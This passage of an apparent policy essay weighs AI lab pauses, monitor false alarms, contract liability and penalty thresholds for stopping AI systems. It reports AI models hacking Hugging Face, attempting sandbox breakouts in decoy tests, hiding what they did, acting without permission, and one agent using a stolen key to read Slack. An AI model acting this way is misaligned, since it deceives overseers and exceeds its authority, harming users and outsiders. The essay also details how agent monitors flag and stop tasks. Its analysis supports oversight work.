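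None of the four frameworks specifies who should bear the cost of an unnecessary pause, and none sets a penalty for the person who called for it. Microsoft promises protection from retaliation to employees who report concerns about its framework. xAI mentions whistleblower protection for staff who warn government agencies of an imminent threat to public safety. The Google DeepMind and Meta documents have no comparable clause.

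### Four pauses

The labs' behaviour in 2026 shows more than the documents do about how these powers work.

| Pause | Trigger | Who decided | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI halts some reinforcement learning** | Its models' attack on Hugging Face in July | OpenAI; no individual named | Two weeks, and until August 28 for the largest run |
| **OpenAI slows work on Astra** | Tests on which it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability | OpenAI, under its framework | From August 7; release on September 3 |
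| **OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra** | Deception and unauthorised actions in internal tests | OpenAI, after its researchers raised concerns | No new date given |
| **Anthropic holds back general releases** | Filters against misuse that fell below its standard | Anthropic; Amodei announced it on November 30 | Until the filters improve |

The companies mostly write "we" when they describe these decisions, so it is hard to tell who first raised an alarm and who overruled whom. GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception, because OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained its problems publicly in a Wall Street Journal interview, which Gangwar (2026) relays in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. By letting her do so, OpenAI at least did not disown the people who found the problems.

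### Was the danger real?

OpenAI found out about the Hugging Face attack only about a week after it happened, Fortune (2026) reports, and halted its training to prevent another one. It first stopped its research models from running wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. The two-week break in reinforcement learning gave it time to seal off its research environments and extend its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which a model used tools.

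Later tests suggest that another incident was a serious possibility. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes decoys based on the attack. Researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when it ran without OpenAI's product safeguards. OpenAI also believes that those safeguards, as they stood in July, would have prevented the original attack. That supports the pause, because it means that research models were running without a protection that customers' models already had. It also suggests that much of the delay happened because OpenAI had not installed that protection earlier.

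After a few days of testing Astra, OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of its framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The company paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow down until it had the right safeguards.

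By September 1 OpenAI was confident that Astra met the standard. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI was evaluating its own model, but working attacks are fairly strong evidence of what the model can do.

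So the doubt that prompted the slowdown was justified. It is less clear whether Astra would have done any harm without the slowdown. Astra never tried to break into the security systems in the decoy tests. That might be because it was never likely to attack anyone of its own accord, or because OpenAI had by then trained it more heavily to respect such limits. Part of the delay was spent on that kind of work. People could also have misused the model. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

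GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to judge from outside. According to Gangwar, it did not follow instructions closely enough, concealed what it had or hadn't done, and acted through outside services without asking permission. These findings come from OpenAI's internal tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat because the company has withheld the model. They are still believable, because OpenAI had little to gain from making its own product look dishonest. It had expected the model to be a major improvement and could have announced it at its developer conference on September 29. The findings are also a reason not to read too much into good results for one version, since only weeks earlier OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date.

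It is too soon for later evidence on whether Anthropic's hold on releases was needed. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic also delayed the full internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. These holds are separate from the six-week delay to pretraining, which no specific fault prompted. A finding that classifiers are too weak can be wrong, so the hold on releases could in principle prove to be a false alarm.

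However, someone outside Anthropic would have to check, because the company chose the standard, ran the tests and decided that its filters had failed. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, who now work inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models, are the best prospect for an outside opinion. They could compare the old filters with the new ones and judge whether the weeks of delay achieved much.

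### What the pauses cost

None of the companies has put a dollar figure on these costs. OpenAI's two August pauses overlapped, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay each one caused. A spokesperson quoted by Fortune said that Astra had been delayed "a certain number of weeks", first because everything stopped after Hugging Face and then because the company took extra time over safety. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model on September 3, after further testing. Customers got it weeks late, with stricter safeguards that sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

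Some of the cost will outlast the pause. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it watches, though the figure varies a good deal. A lab that spent $100 million running models under this system would need about another $20 million to monitor them. OpenAI will pay for this monitoring even in weeks without an alarm. The pause also disrupted safety research, because many of the suspended tasks were on the same computers. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so it seems to have recognised that a pause can delay research that would make another pause unnecessary.

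Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost less than it sounds. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and OpenAI had launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before, so it still had several recent products to sell. Customers missed an upgrade, mainly for long unsupervised tasks, but lost nothing they already had. A smaller lab that had spent a year's money on its only model would be in a much worse position, and its safety team would know that when deciding whether to speak up.

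Anthropic's customers kept their existing models too. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the pretraining delay does not affect the current range, although the separate hold on releases did push back some launches. Amodei called the delays to release and to internal use "costly" without saying how costly. The clearest sign of the cost is the expensive staff time that will not go into the next product. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

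Investors did not seem to mind the pause. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is weak evidence that shareholders will reward a pause, because the stock had been trading for less than two weeks, and rumours that same weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may have affected the price more. Still, the shares would probably have fallen if shareholders had expected the delay to do serious damage.

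A lab that pauses also loses ground to its rivals, and how much depends on what they do in the meantime. RogerDearnaley says that OpenAI had to slow down by about the same amount in the autumn because of its own safety problems. If that is right, Anthropic could pause for six weeks without falling much further behind than if neither company had stopped. Nobody had arranged this, and Anthropic could not have counted on it when it rewrote its policy in February.

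## Who pays when a safeguard stops a customer's legitimate work?

People at the labs decided on the pauses of August and November 2026, but the most frequent kind of pause is automatic and can stop a customer's task. OpenAI warned customers about this on September 1, two days before it released the delayed Astra. It said its safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long jobs by an agent (a model that carries out many steps on its own) and tasks with no obvious link to hacking. The company expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, it also acknowledged that the limits on access would keep some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

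### What the customer sees

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and actions alongside the conversation. It checks for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by deleting data without being asked. The monitor runs while the agent works and does not approve each step, so some harm can happen before it intervenes. If it detects a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation.

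In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review what the agent did and let it continue. Companies that build Astra into their own software through OpenAI's API can't resume a stopped task. Their software receives an error code, and OpenAI advises developers to halt further actions in that conversation, keep their records, avoid retrying automatically and check the work the agent had already done. Checking can be slow if the agent was halfway through changing a thousand files.

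OpenAI gives its own teams 30 minutes to clear a critical alert before it pauses their work, but it pauses API customers without giving them that time. Its staff can investigate each critical alert from the company's own research, but they probably could not investigate every customer's alerts.

With a different safeguard, a false alarm delays the user only for a moment. For some high-risk uses, OpenAI monitors patterns inside the model for signs that it is about to write something harmful. If those signs appear, the answer pauses on the user's screen while a second program checks it, and continues if the check finds nothing wrong.

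### How often the safeguards are wrong

A false-positive rate is the share of harmless tasks that a safeguard wrongly stops. The closest figures to this in OpenAI's system card come from tests, not from customers' everyday work.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 4.7% of harmless biology requests, up from about 1% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2%. OpenAI tested the model without the outer safeguards and found a smaller rise in needless refusals, from about 1.1% to 2.2%.

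For agents, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and let Astra finish them in a simulation. The monitor flagged 34 of them, about one in 1,600, at severity 3 or higher on a scale that ends at 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The rate includes all flags at these levels, whether or not they were false alarms, and the examples OpenAI published look like real overreach. In one, an agent assigned to investigate duplicate notifications extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages.

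The monitor's most serious rating, severity 4, is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI writes that, apart from deliberate tests of the monitor, only false positives had ever reached that level.

Even a low false alarm rate can stop many harmless tasks. Suppose customers run 10 million tasks a day and a monitor wrongly stops one harmless task in 10,000. That makes 1,000 mistaken stops a day, or 365,000 a year. If 100 of the 10 million tasks are dangerous and the monitor catches 90 of them, about 92% of its stops are still false alarms. This doesn't make it a bad monitor, because dangerous tasks are so rare in this example that even a small error rate on harmless tasks produces more false alarms than correct stops.

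Long jobs are more likely to be stopped by mistake. If each step has an independent one in 10,000 chance of triggering a mistaken stop, a job of 2,000 steps has about an 18% chance of being cut short. The same monitor would rarely stop a chatbot from answering a short question.

### What the contracts provide

Business customers accept most of the risk when they agree to Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* or OpenAI's services agreement. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement contains a refund rule, an exclusion of indirect losses and a 12-month cap. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, shows the same provisions in a version dated January 2026.

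| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounds for suspension** | The law requires it, the customer has broken the rules, or it is necessary to prevent or end a security emergency | Anthropic reasonably believes that there is a risk to the service, a breach by the customer or its users, or a legal bar; also a large rise in costs or the loss of a supplier |
| **Notice** | Reasonable efforts to warn first, but no warning where that is reasonably necessary | Reasonable efforts to give written notice |
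| **Money back** | Fees are non-refundable unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise | No liability for any loss that a suspension causes |
| **Reliability** | "As is", apart from a warranty that the service matches its documentation | "As available", with no warranty of uninterrupted use |
| **Limit on other claims** | No lost profits or other indirect losses; total capped at the past 12 months' payments, with exceptions such as gross negligence | No lost profits, other indirect losses or cost of a substitute; total capped at the past 12 months' fees |

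The customer bears the loss, but the difference in the first row could matter after a false alarm. Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief, which can still be wrong. OpenAI's emergency power covers suspensions that are "necessary", so a customer could argue that stopping harmless work was unnecessary and therefore broke the agreement. Even if that argument succeeded, the customer would normally recover only direct losses. Stopping one task may not count as a suspension, since both clauses seem to be written for whole accounts or services.

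In cloud contracts, "service credits" usually means a discount after an outage, but at OpenAI it means the customer's prepaid balance, which the company can suspend along with the account.

Customers who buy through a cloud company may get a promise of uptime, the share of time that a service is available. Compute Law Blog's *Cloud and hosting agreements and SLAs for AI workloads* reports that the big cloud companies, including Google, usually promise between 99% and 99.95% for AI services. Over a 30-day month, that allows between about 22 minutes and seven hours of downtime. If the company misses its target, the customer gets credits, which are usually capped and the only remedy. Microsoft's promise for the OpenAI models it resells on its Azure cloud covers only uptime, not speed or the quality of the answers. If a monitor stops one customer's task while the service runs normally for everyone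 else, the service probably still counts as available.

Azure customers also pay for output they cannot use. According to a forum answer on Microsoft Learn about a job that produced thousands of blank lines, Azure charges for all the text a model processes or generates. By that rule, a customer would pay for everything an agent wrote before the monitor stopped it.

A reseller's customer may also have a contract with the lab. Anthropic (2024) wrote separate terms between itself and companies that use Claude through Vertex, Google's AI platform.

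### A hypothetical job stopped at hour 38

Tolland, an invented payroll company, uses an agent through OpenAI's API to move its clients' records into a new database. The job should take 40 hours and cost $100 an hour. In hour 38, the agent deletes a batch of duplicate records, as Tolland had instructed. The monitor flags this as unauthorised destruction of data and ends the conversation.

Two engineers spend a day working out which records have moved. Tolland then starts over and misses a deadline, and a client deducts $10,000 from its bill.

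| Loss | Amount | Who bears it under OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Computing: fees for 38 wasted hours** | $3,800 | Tolland, because fees are normally non-refundable |
| **Rework: the engineers' day** | $1,600 | Tolland, unless it can prove a breach and that this was a direct loss |
| **Delay: the client's deduction** | $10,000 | Tolland, because this is probably an indirect loss |

Tolland's loss totals $15,400. If it paid OpenAI $60,000 over the past year, the liability cap is far above that loss and makes no difference. The rule against refunds and the exclusion of indirect losses are what hurt Tolland. Under Anthropic's terms, it would recover nothing if the stop counted as a suspension. On Azure, it would probably pay for the wasted output and get no uptime credit.

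OpenAI collects $7,800 for a job that should have cost $4,000. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it, and losing an annoyed customer may cost OpenAI more than the extra $3,800, but the mistake still brings in revenue.

Tolland could have made the loss much smaller by saving its progress every four hours. It could then have restarted from hour 36, wasting only $200 in fees, and might have met the deadline. In Codex, an engineer might have recognised the deletion and let the agent continue. The job would then have waited only until somebody noticed, which could still have taken all night.

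### How a customer can appeal

The review button in ChatGPT and Codex is the quickest appeal, and it rightly leaves the decision to the user. The monitor is meant to catch an agent doing something its user did not want, and the user generally knows whether they wanted it. The button would make little sense for safeguards against misuse, where the user is the person suspected of wrongdoing.

API customers have less information. Business customers can set up automatic alerts so that their own security staff can investigate, but this doesn't restart the task. OpenAI also can't always explain why the task was stopped, because it has promised some customers not to retain their data. Those customers have to argue that the monitor was wrong without knowing what triggered it.

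Both contracts provide for restoring a suspended account once the problem behind the suspension is fixed, but a customer who did nothing wrong has no problem to fix. OpenAI will cooperate to restore access once it has verified that the customer has "resolved the condition requiring suspension", and Anthropic will try to restore it after the cause "is cured, where curable". In a formal dispute, the two sides must first try to settle informally, for 45 days with Anthropic and 60 with OpenAI, and then go to arbitration, which would hardly be worth it for Tolland's $15,400. An OpenAI customer can also dispute an invoice within 30 days, though the rule on refunds still applies.

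OpenAI concedes that action against whole accounts is a "coarse tool" and may stop valuable defensive work. Companies that serve many people through one account can label each user's traffic so that OpenAI can restrict one user instead of the whole account.

Security professionals can also apply in advance for Daybreak Blue, which gives vetted users more freedom. In OpenAI's tests of requests to demonstrate that a software flaw was exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% under the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For people who qualify, this access is far more useful than a right to complain after their work is blocked.

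### Should the lab pay?

The best reason to leave the loss with customers is that they can often reduce it easily, as Tolland could have by saving its progress. They also know how much they would lose from a delay. OpenAI can't tell whether an agent is tidying up a hobby project or finishing a payroll run that thousands of people depend on. If it had to cover every loss, it would have to charge everyone more or turn away the customers with the most to lose.

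Payouts could also make a lab less careful. OpenAI can reduce mistaken stops by building a better monitor or, more quickly, by letting more suspicious activity through. If the lab had to pay for every false alarm while outsiders bore much of the harm from a real threat it missed, as Hugging Face did, it would have a reason to let more through.

But only the lab can improve the monitor. Tolland can prepare for a stop but cannot make the monitor better at recognising duplicate records. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Service terms* also makes users responsible for the actions of the company's always-on agents, called dots, and of related features. So a user may have to answer for what an agent does when the monitor misses a problem, and may also lose the work when the monitor stops it by mistake.

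The lab bears some costs too, because it pays for the monitoring and may lose frustrated customers to a rival. OpenAI has promised to keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce needless interruptions. But lost business is a weak signal of false alarms if customers can't tell a mistaken stop from a justified one, or if rivals' safeguards are just as prone to them.

Refunding the fees for work wasted by a mistaken stop would solve part of this problem. Tolland would recover only $3,800 of its $15,400 loss, but OpenAI would no longer be paid twice for the same work. If one task in 1,000 ended this way, and those tasks were of average size, refunds would come to at most about 0.1% of the lab's revenue from tasks. Long jobs are more likely to be stopped by mistake, so the real figure would be higher, but probably still too low to tempt a lab to loosen its safeguards. Full compensation at Tolland's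 ratio of losses to fees would cost about four times as much as refunds, and one customer with a very expensive deadline could push the cost far higher.

Someone would have to decide which stops were mistaken, and a lab that judged its own monitor would have a reason to find few mistakes. User reviews in Codex could provide a rough check. If users looked at what the agent had done and let it continue nine times out of ten, the lab would find it hard to argue that most of its API stops were justified.

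## How should penalties for wrongful and missed stops compare?

A refund would penalize a lab for each mistaken stop of a customer's job. Whether that would make the lab too slow to stop depends on the penalty it faces for letting something dangerous keep running. The engineer at Carrow and her head of research are in a similar position, though they are more likely to lose a promotion than to owe a refund. Simple arithmetic shows how large one penalty should be relative to the other.

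### When is it worth pausing?

Call the cost to society of a false alarm C and the cost of a missed alarm L, and let p be the probability that the danger is real. Someone who pauses risks a false alarm, so the expected cost of pausing is (1 − p) × C. Someone who carries on risks a missed alarm, at an expected cost of p × L. Pausing is the better choice when (1 − p) × C is smaller than p × L. Rearranging gives the stopping threshold:

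p > C/(C + L)

Suppose a false alarm at Carrow costs $20 million, counting the $9 million of idle chips, the hospital group's delay and some lost business, and a real escape would cost $2 billion. The threshold for pausing is then 20/2,020, or about 1%. The engineer put the chance of an escape at one in five, so the expected cost of pausing was $16 million and the expected cost of carrying on was $400 million. Carrow would have been right to pause even if she had thought the chance was one in fifty.

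Doctors face the same choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic rule that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with L and H with C gives the formula above.

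L should be a net figure, the harm a pause prevents minus the cost of the pause, because a pause costs money even when the danger is real. If a $20 million pause prevents $2.02 billion of harm, L is $2 billion. If the pause prevents only half that harm, the threshold roughly doubles, to 2%.

Nobody can estimate L precisely for an AI system, but a rough figure is often enough. If an escape would have cost only $200 million, the threshold would be 9%, and the engineer's probability of one in five would still be well above it.

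Lawmakers have rarely considered the cost of stopping an AI system. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of the legal power to halt AI systems, Perez (2026) found only two proposals that did. One was California's S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

### What the person deciding stands to lose

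The engineer won't pay the $20 million or the $2 billion. She pays whatever her employer and colleagues do to her afterwards. Let f be her penalty for a false alarm and m her penalty for a missed one, counting lost pay, lost standing and anything else she minds about. If she considers only her own interests, the same reasoning leads her to stop when p exceeds

f/(f + m)

Suppose a false alarm would cost her five months' pay, through a lost bonus, and a missed alarm only one month's, because a dozen other people also failed to notice the danger. With f = 5 and m = 1, her threshold for speaking up is 5/6, or 83%. If the chance that the danger is real is one in five, she keeps quiet, because the expected cost of speaking up is four months' pay and the expected cost of silence is about six days' pay.

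Her threshold matches society's only if f/m equals C/L. At Carrow, C/L is 1 to 100, so her penalty for a missed alarm has to be 100 times her penalty for a false one. Equal penalties would give her a threshold of 50%, even though they may sound fair.

People seem to weigh their own stakes in roughly this way. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 people, nearly all of them practising physicians, six invented cases of a possible lung clot or a possible relapse of leukaemia. As the benefit of treatment shrank relative to its harm, fewer chose to treat, as the formula predicts. The researchers also asked how much each participant would regret failing to treat a sick patient, and how much they would regret treating a healthy one. A threshold calculated from those regrets predicted their choices slightly better than one calculated from the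 medical evidence, although the difference was borderline significant. A model that combined the two predicted them best.

The instructions had already given these physicians the probability above which they should treat. The survey was small and used imaginary patients, but it suggests that a lab can't set its staff's threshold by writing "1%" in a policy while leaving the penalties unchanged.

### When reviewers punish a correct stop

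So far the engineer has risked nothing by stopping when the danger is real. But reviewers may take a correct stop for a false alarm, because the harm it prevented never happened. Suppose they treat a share q of correct stops as wrongful. Her expected penalty for stopping rises to (1 − p) × f + p × q × f, while her expected penalty for carrying on is still p × m. She now stops only when p exceeds

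f/(m + f(1 − q))

With f = 5, m = 1 and q = 0.2, the threshold is 5/(1 + 4), or 100%. Even if she is certain that the model is escaping, stopping carries a one in five chance of a penalty of 5. That averages to 1, the same as the penalty for staying silent, so she gains nothing by stopping, however likely an escape is. If q were any higher, she would do better to stay silent even when she was certain.

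| Penalties | No correct stops misjudged | One in ten misjudged | One in five misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **f = 5, m = 1** | 83% | 91% | 100% |
| **f = 1, m = 1** | 50% | 53% | 56% |
| **f = 1, m = 10** | 9.1% | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| **f = 1, m = 100** | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.99% |

Misjudgement raises the threshold a lot in the top row and hardly at all in the bottom row. The threshold reaches 100% when q equals m/f, which can happen only if her penalty for a false alarm is at least as large as her penalty for a missed stop. Labs will never judge every stop correctly, so they have a further reason to keep f small.

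Reviewers can also overlook missed stops. If only one in ten is traced to the person who could have prevented it, a penalty of 100 becomes an expected penalty of 10, and the threshold in the bottom row rises to about 9%. *Legal Error* (Schwartz, 1998), a survey of how courts' mistakes affect behaviour, gives the example of a driver for whom slowing down would cost $4 and spare other people $6 of expected harm. She ought to slow down, but if courts would hold her liable only half the time, doing so saves her just $3 in expected liability, so she keeps her speed.

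When people face a yes-or-no choice, as the engineer does, punishing the innocent and letting the guilty go both make them less likely to follow the rule. The usual economic theory treats the two mistakes as equally damaging, but *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) shows that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence more if people particularly dislike risk or losses. By analogy, if f and m are equal, a lab probably does more harm by punishing a tenth of its correct stops than by overlooking a tenth of its missed alarms.

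Before a lab punishes anyone for an unjustified pause, it has to decide how sure it must be that the pause was unjustified. Kaplow studies this problem for courts in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, and mentions that it also arises in firing and promotion. In his model, some people are tempted to do something harmful and others want to do something useful that looks similar. A weaker standard of proof deters more of the harmful acts but also more of the useful ones. The best standard depends on how common each kind of act is and how much is at stake, so it would match the "more likely than not" test only by coincidence.

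If honest stops far outnumber malicious ones, a lab should require strong evidence before it punishes anyone for a stop. The case for requiring it is stronger for pauses than in Kaplow's model, where people deterred from acting lose only their own benefit. If an engineer is too afraid to stop a dangerous run, other people may lose $2 billion.

These results about incentives are theoretical. Schwartz found no good evidence on how often courts make such mistakes or how much people respond to them. The 20% used here for misjudged stops is only an illustration.

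### What the formulas leave out

The formulas treat the engineer's probability as fixed, but she could have changed it by checking. Suppose a half-hour check would show whether an escape is real. If she checks before anyone pauses the system, she avoids a false alarm, but a real escape might succeed in the meantime. Pausing at once has an expected cost of $16 million. Checking first is cheaper only if a real escape has less than a 4% chance of succeeding in that half hour, because 20% × 4% × $2 billion is also $16 million.

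It is usually better to pause and check at the same time. Nine idle days cost Carrow $9 million in chips, so a half-hour pause costs about $21,000, provided the run can restart as soon as she has the answer. Much of C therefore depends on how fast the lab can investigate, which she mostly doesn't control.

A modest penalty for false alarms gives an engineer a reason to check first, but a large one may make her check for too long. Schwartz explains that when people can choose how much care to take, fear of a mistaken verdict often makes them take too much. An engineer who wants a third colleague's opinion before raising the alarm may be protecting herself while putting people outside the lab at greater risk.

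The formulas also assume that every alarm is honest. Someone could halt a run to spite a rival team, and railways have long dealt with a similar problem. Perez describes an alarm handle from 1933 that carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use. Greater Anglia, an English train company, counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. London's railway byelaws set a fine for setting off an emergency system "without reasonable cause". Under a rule like that, f depends on why someone raised the alarm, so a passenger who honestly mistakes steam for smoke would not be fined.

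If Carrow took away a $50,000 bonus for a false alarm, the matching penalty for a missed stop would be $5 million, which few engineers could pay. A penalty larger than everything an engineer owns has no more effect on her than one that takes exactly that much. If the most she can lose is $500,000, the penalty for a false alarm should be no more than $5,000. So a lab that wants the right ratio will mostly have to lower f, because it can't raise m very far.

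Companies face the same limit at a larger scale. A lab with $10 billion to lose will treat a $1 trillion disaster as a $10 billion one. If a false alarm costs it $20 million, it will pause the system only when the probability of disaster reaches about 0.2%, a hundred times the correct threshold. Ordinary insurance may not close this gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, but describes catastrophic risks as "another story".

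### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply?

A general principle of law and economics, the study of how legal rules change behaviour, is that a loss should fall on whoever can reduce it at the lowest cost, the "least-cost avoider". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the idea from Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law and adds that where several people could each reduce the harm, anyone with nothing at stake is likely to do too little.

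Several people could have prevented Carrow's false alarm or resolved it sooner. Her colleague could have labelled the server correctly in a few minutes, the engineer might have been able to look up the address, and the investigators could perhaps have traced it in less than nine days. Only the lab can make all of these improvements, by keeping an accurate register of its machines and having someone on call at night who can read it.

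The principle gives the wrong answer, though, if we apply it only to false alarms, because the engineer can prevent all of them at no cost by never raising an alarm. We therefore have to consider false and missed alarms together, and ask who can best tell a real danger from a false alarm.

Who should be liable may change as the technology improves. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models a professional, such as a doctor, who can double-check an AI system's advice, and a developer who can make the advice more accurate. Making the professional liable for harm gives them the right incentive to check, while making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest in accuracy. Professional liability is better only when checking is crucial and liability would lead the professional to check. Once the system is accurate enough, the developer should be liable.

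The model is about bad advice, but a monitor that stops customers' jobs raises a similar problem. While the monitor is crude, it makes sense to give a customer like Tolland some reason to save its work and review what the agent did. As the monitor improves and human review adds less, the case for leaving losses with the customer weakens.

The law has not settled who should pay for a wrongful stop. Perez surveyed forty AI laws, policies and other instruments and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. Even the instruments that require a system to have a means of stopping leave open who is liable when it is used wrongly.

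### The alarm-raiser pays

The best argument for penalizing the engineer for a false alarm is that she knows better than anyone how good her evidence is, and a small penalty gives her a reason to look up the address before she wakes her boss. It also gives someone with a grudge a reason to leave the run alone.

A person who raises an alarm gets almost none of the benefit when she is right, so even a small penalty for a false alarm can outweigh what she gains from speaking up. Fear of that penalty may keep her quiet when she is the only person who has noticed anything.

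She also may have only recommended a stop. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. Perez points out that this addresses cases where the person who sees a hazard is not the person entitled to act on it. A recommendation is far cheaper than a shutdown. If a phone call at night costs Carrow $2,000 in staff time, it is worth making whenever it has more than a one in a million chance of preventing a $2 billion loss.

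Any real penalty for an honest report is therefore hard to justify. If raising an alarm takes no effort, people may raise so many that nobody listens, but a short conversation about the evidence is probably enough to discourage the weakest ones.

### The decision-maker pays

The head of research has more control over the loss than the engineer does. She can halt one run or all of them, call in investigators, and restart as soon as they have an answer. If she faces no penalty for a needless pause, she may let it go on too long because restarting feels riskier than waiting.

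However, she would be paying with her own money for a decision that mostly protects other people, and she would have to defend it to reviewers who by then know about the mislabelled server. Perez warns that rules on human oversight can turn the person at the controls into a "liability sponge", who takes the blame without having real control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly complains that the person who approves an AI system's last step is exposed while the designer of the faulty component is not. At Carrow, the designer would be whoever set up a network in which one wrong label could look like an escape.

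A narrower version of this rule is more defensible. Schwartz describes an argument by Marcel Kahan about a fence around a cricket ground. If the fence is lower than the law requires, the owner should pay only for injuries from balls that a legal fence would have blocked. The owner then has no reason to build the fence higher than is worthwhile, even if courts require too high a fence.

The equivalent for a pause is to hold the decision-maker responsible only for the loss that a better decision would have avoided. If she let paperwork extend the pause by a week after a two-day investigation, she would be responsible only for the loss from that extra week.

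### The lab pays

If Carrow bore the whole cost of both errors, its f would equal C and its m would equal L. It would then want to stop at the right threshold, and no regulator would need to work out what that threshold was. No other candidate has this advantage. The lab also employs most of the people who can make false alarms rarer and shorter.

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, makes much the same argument about harm that AI systems do to outsiders. Weil favours strict liability, under which a developer pays whether or not it was careless, because developers are best placed to find precautions and regulators would not first have to agree on how dangerous AI is. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies similar reasoning to wrongful stops. A platform would be responsible for arbitrarily shutting out a user's certified AI agent, or for refusing one without giving a logged reason. Logged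 reasons would have helped OpenAI's API customers, because the company can't always tell them why their jobs stopped.

The two halves of the rule are unlikely to take effect together, because a customer with a contract can easily show that the lab stopped its job, while an outsider may never discover that a lab ignored a warning. Suppose Carrow now bears $10 million of the cost of a false alarm, which is half the total, and $200 million of the cost of a missed stop, which is a tenth. Its threshold is 10/210, or about 5%, which is already too high. If it had to compensate everyone for its false alarms and nothing else changed, its threshold would rise to 20/220, or about 9%.

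Full liability for missed alarms has problems too. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, although society relies heavily on them to find those risks. If Carrow overruled an engineer's written warning, that warning would be very useful to anyone suing Carrow. Carrow might respond by listening to warnings more carefully, or by preventing engineers from putting them in writing. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check on labs in advance.

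Courts will also make mistakes about labs. Immordino and Polo (2008), in *Judicial Errors and Innovative Activity*, find that wrongful verdicts discourage companies from innovating, which could include trying out a new, imperfect monitor. For a narrow class of catastrophes, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* supports a compromise in which developers alone would be liable, without proof of fault but only up to a limit. The limit makes the risk more manageable for the company, but it also lowers m, which raises the probability threshold at which the company will stop.

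Even when the lab has to pay for a false alarm, it can still shift the burden to its staff by firing the engineer who raised it. The lab-pays rule therefore works as intended only alongside good-faith protection for anyone who reasonably believed there was a danger, even if they were wrong. With that protection, the rule seems to me the best starting point of the four, provided that liability for missed alarms grows at least as fast as liability for false ones.

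### The public pays

People outside the lab gain most from a correct stop, so they should arguably share the cost of the false alarms that come with it. Public money could also correct the lab's incentives. If Carrow bears only a tenth of the cost of a missed alarm, it will stop at the right probability if it also bears only a tenth of the cost of a false one. The public would pay $18 million of the $20 million cost of a false alarm, and Carrow's threshold for stopping would be 2/202, or about 1%.

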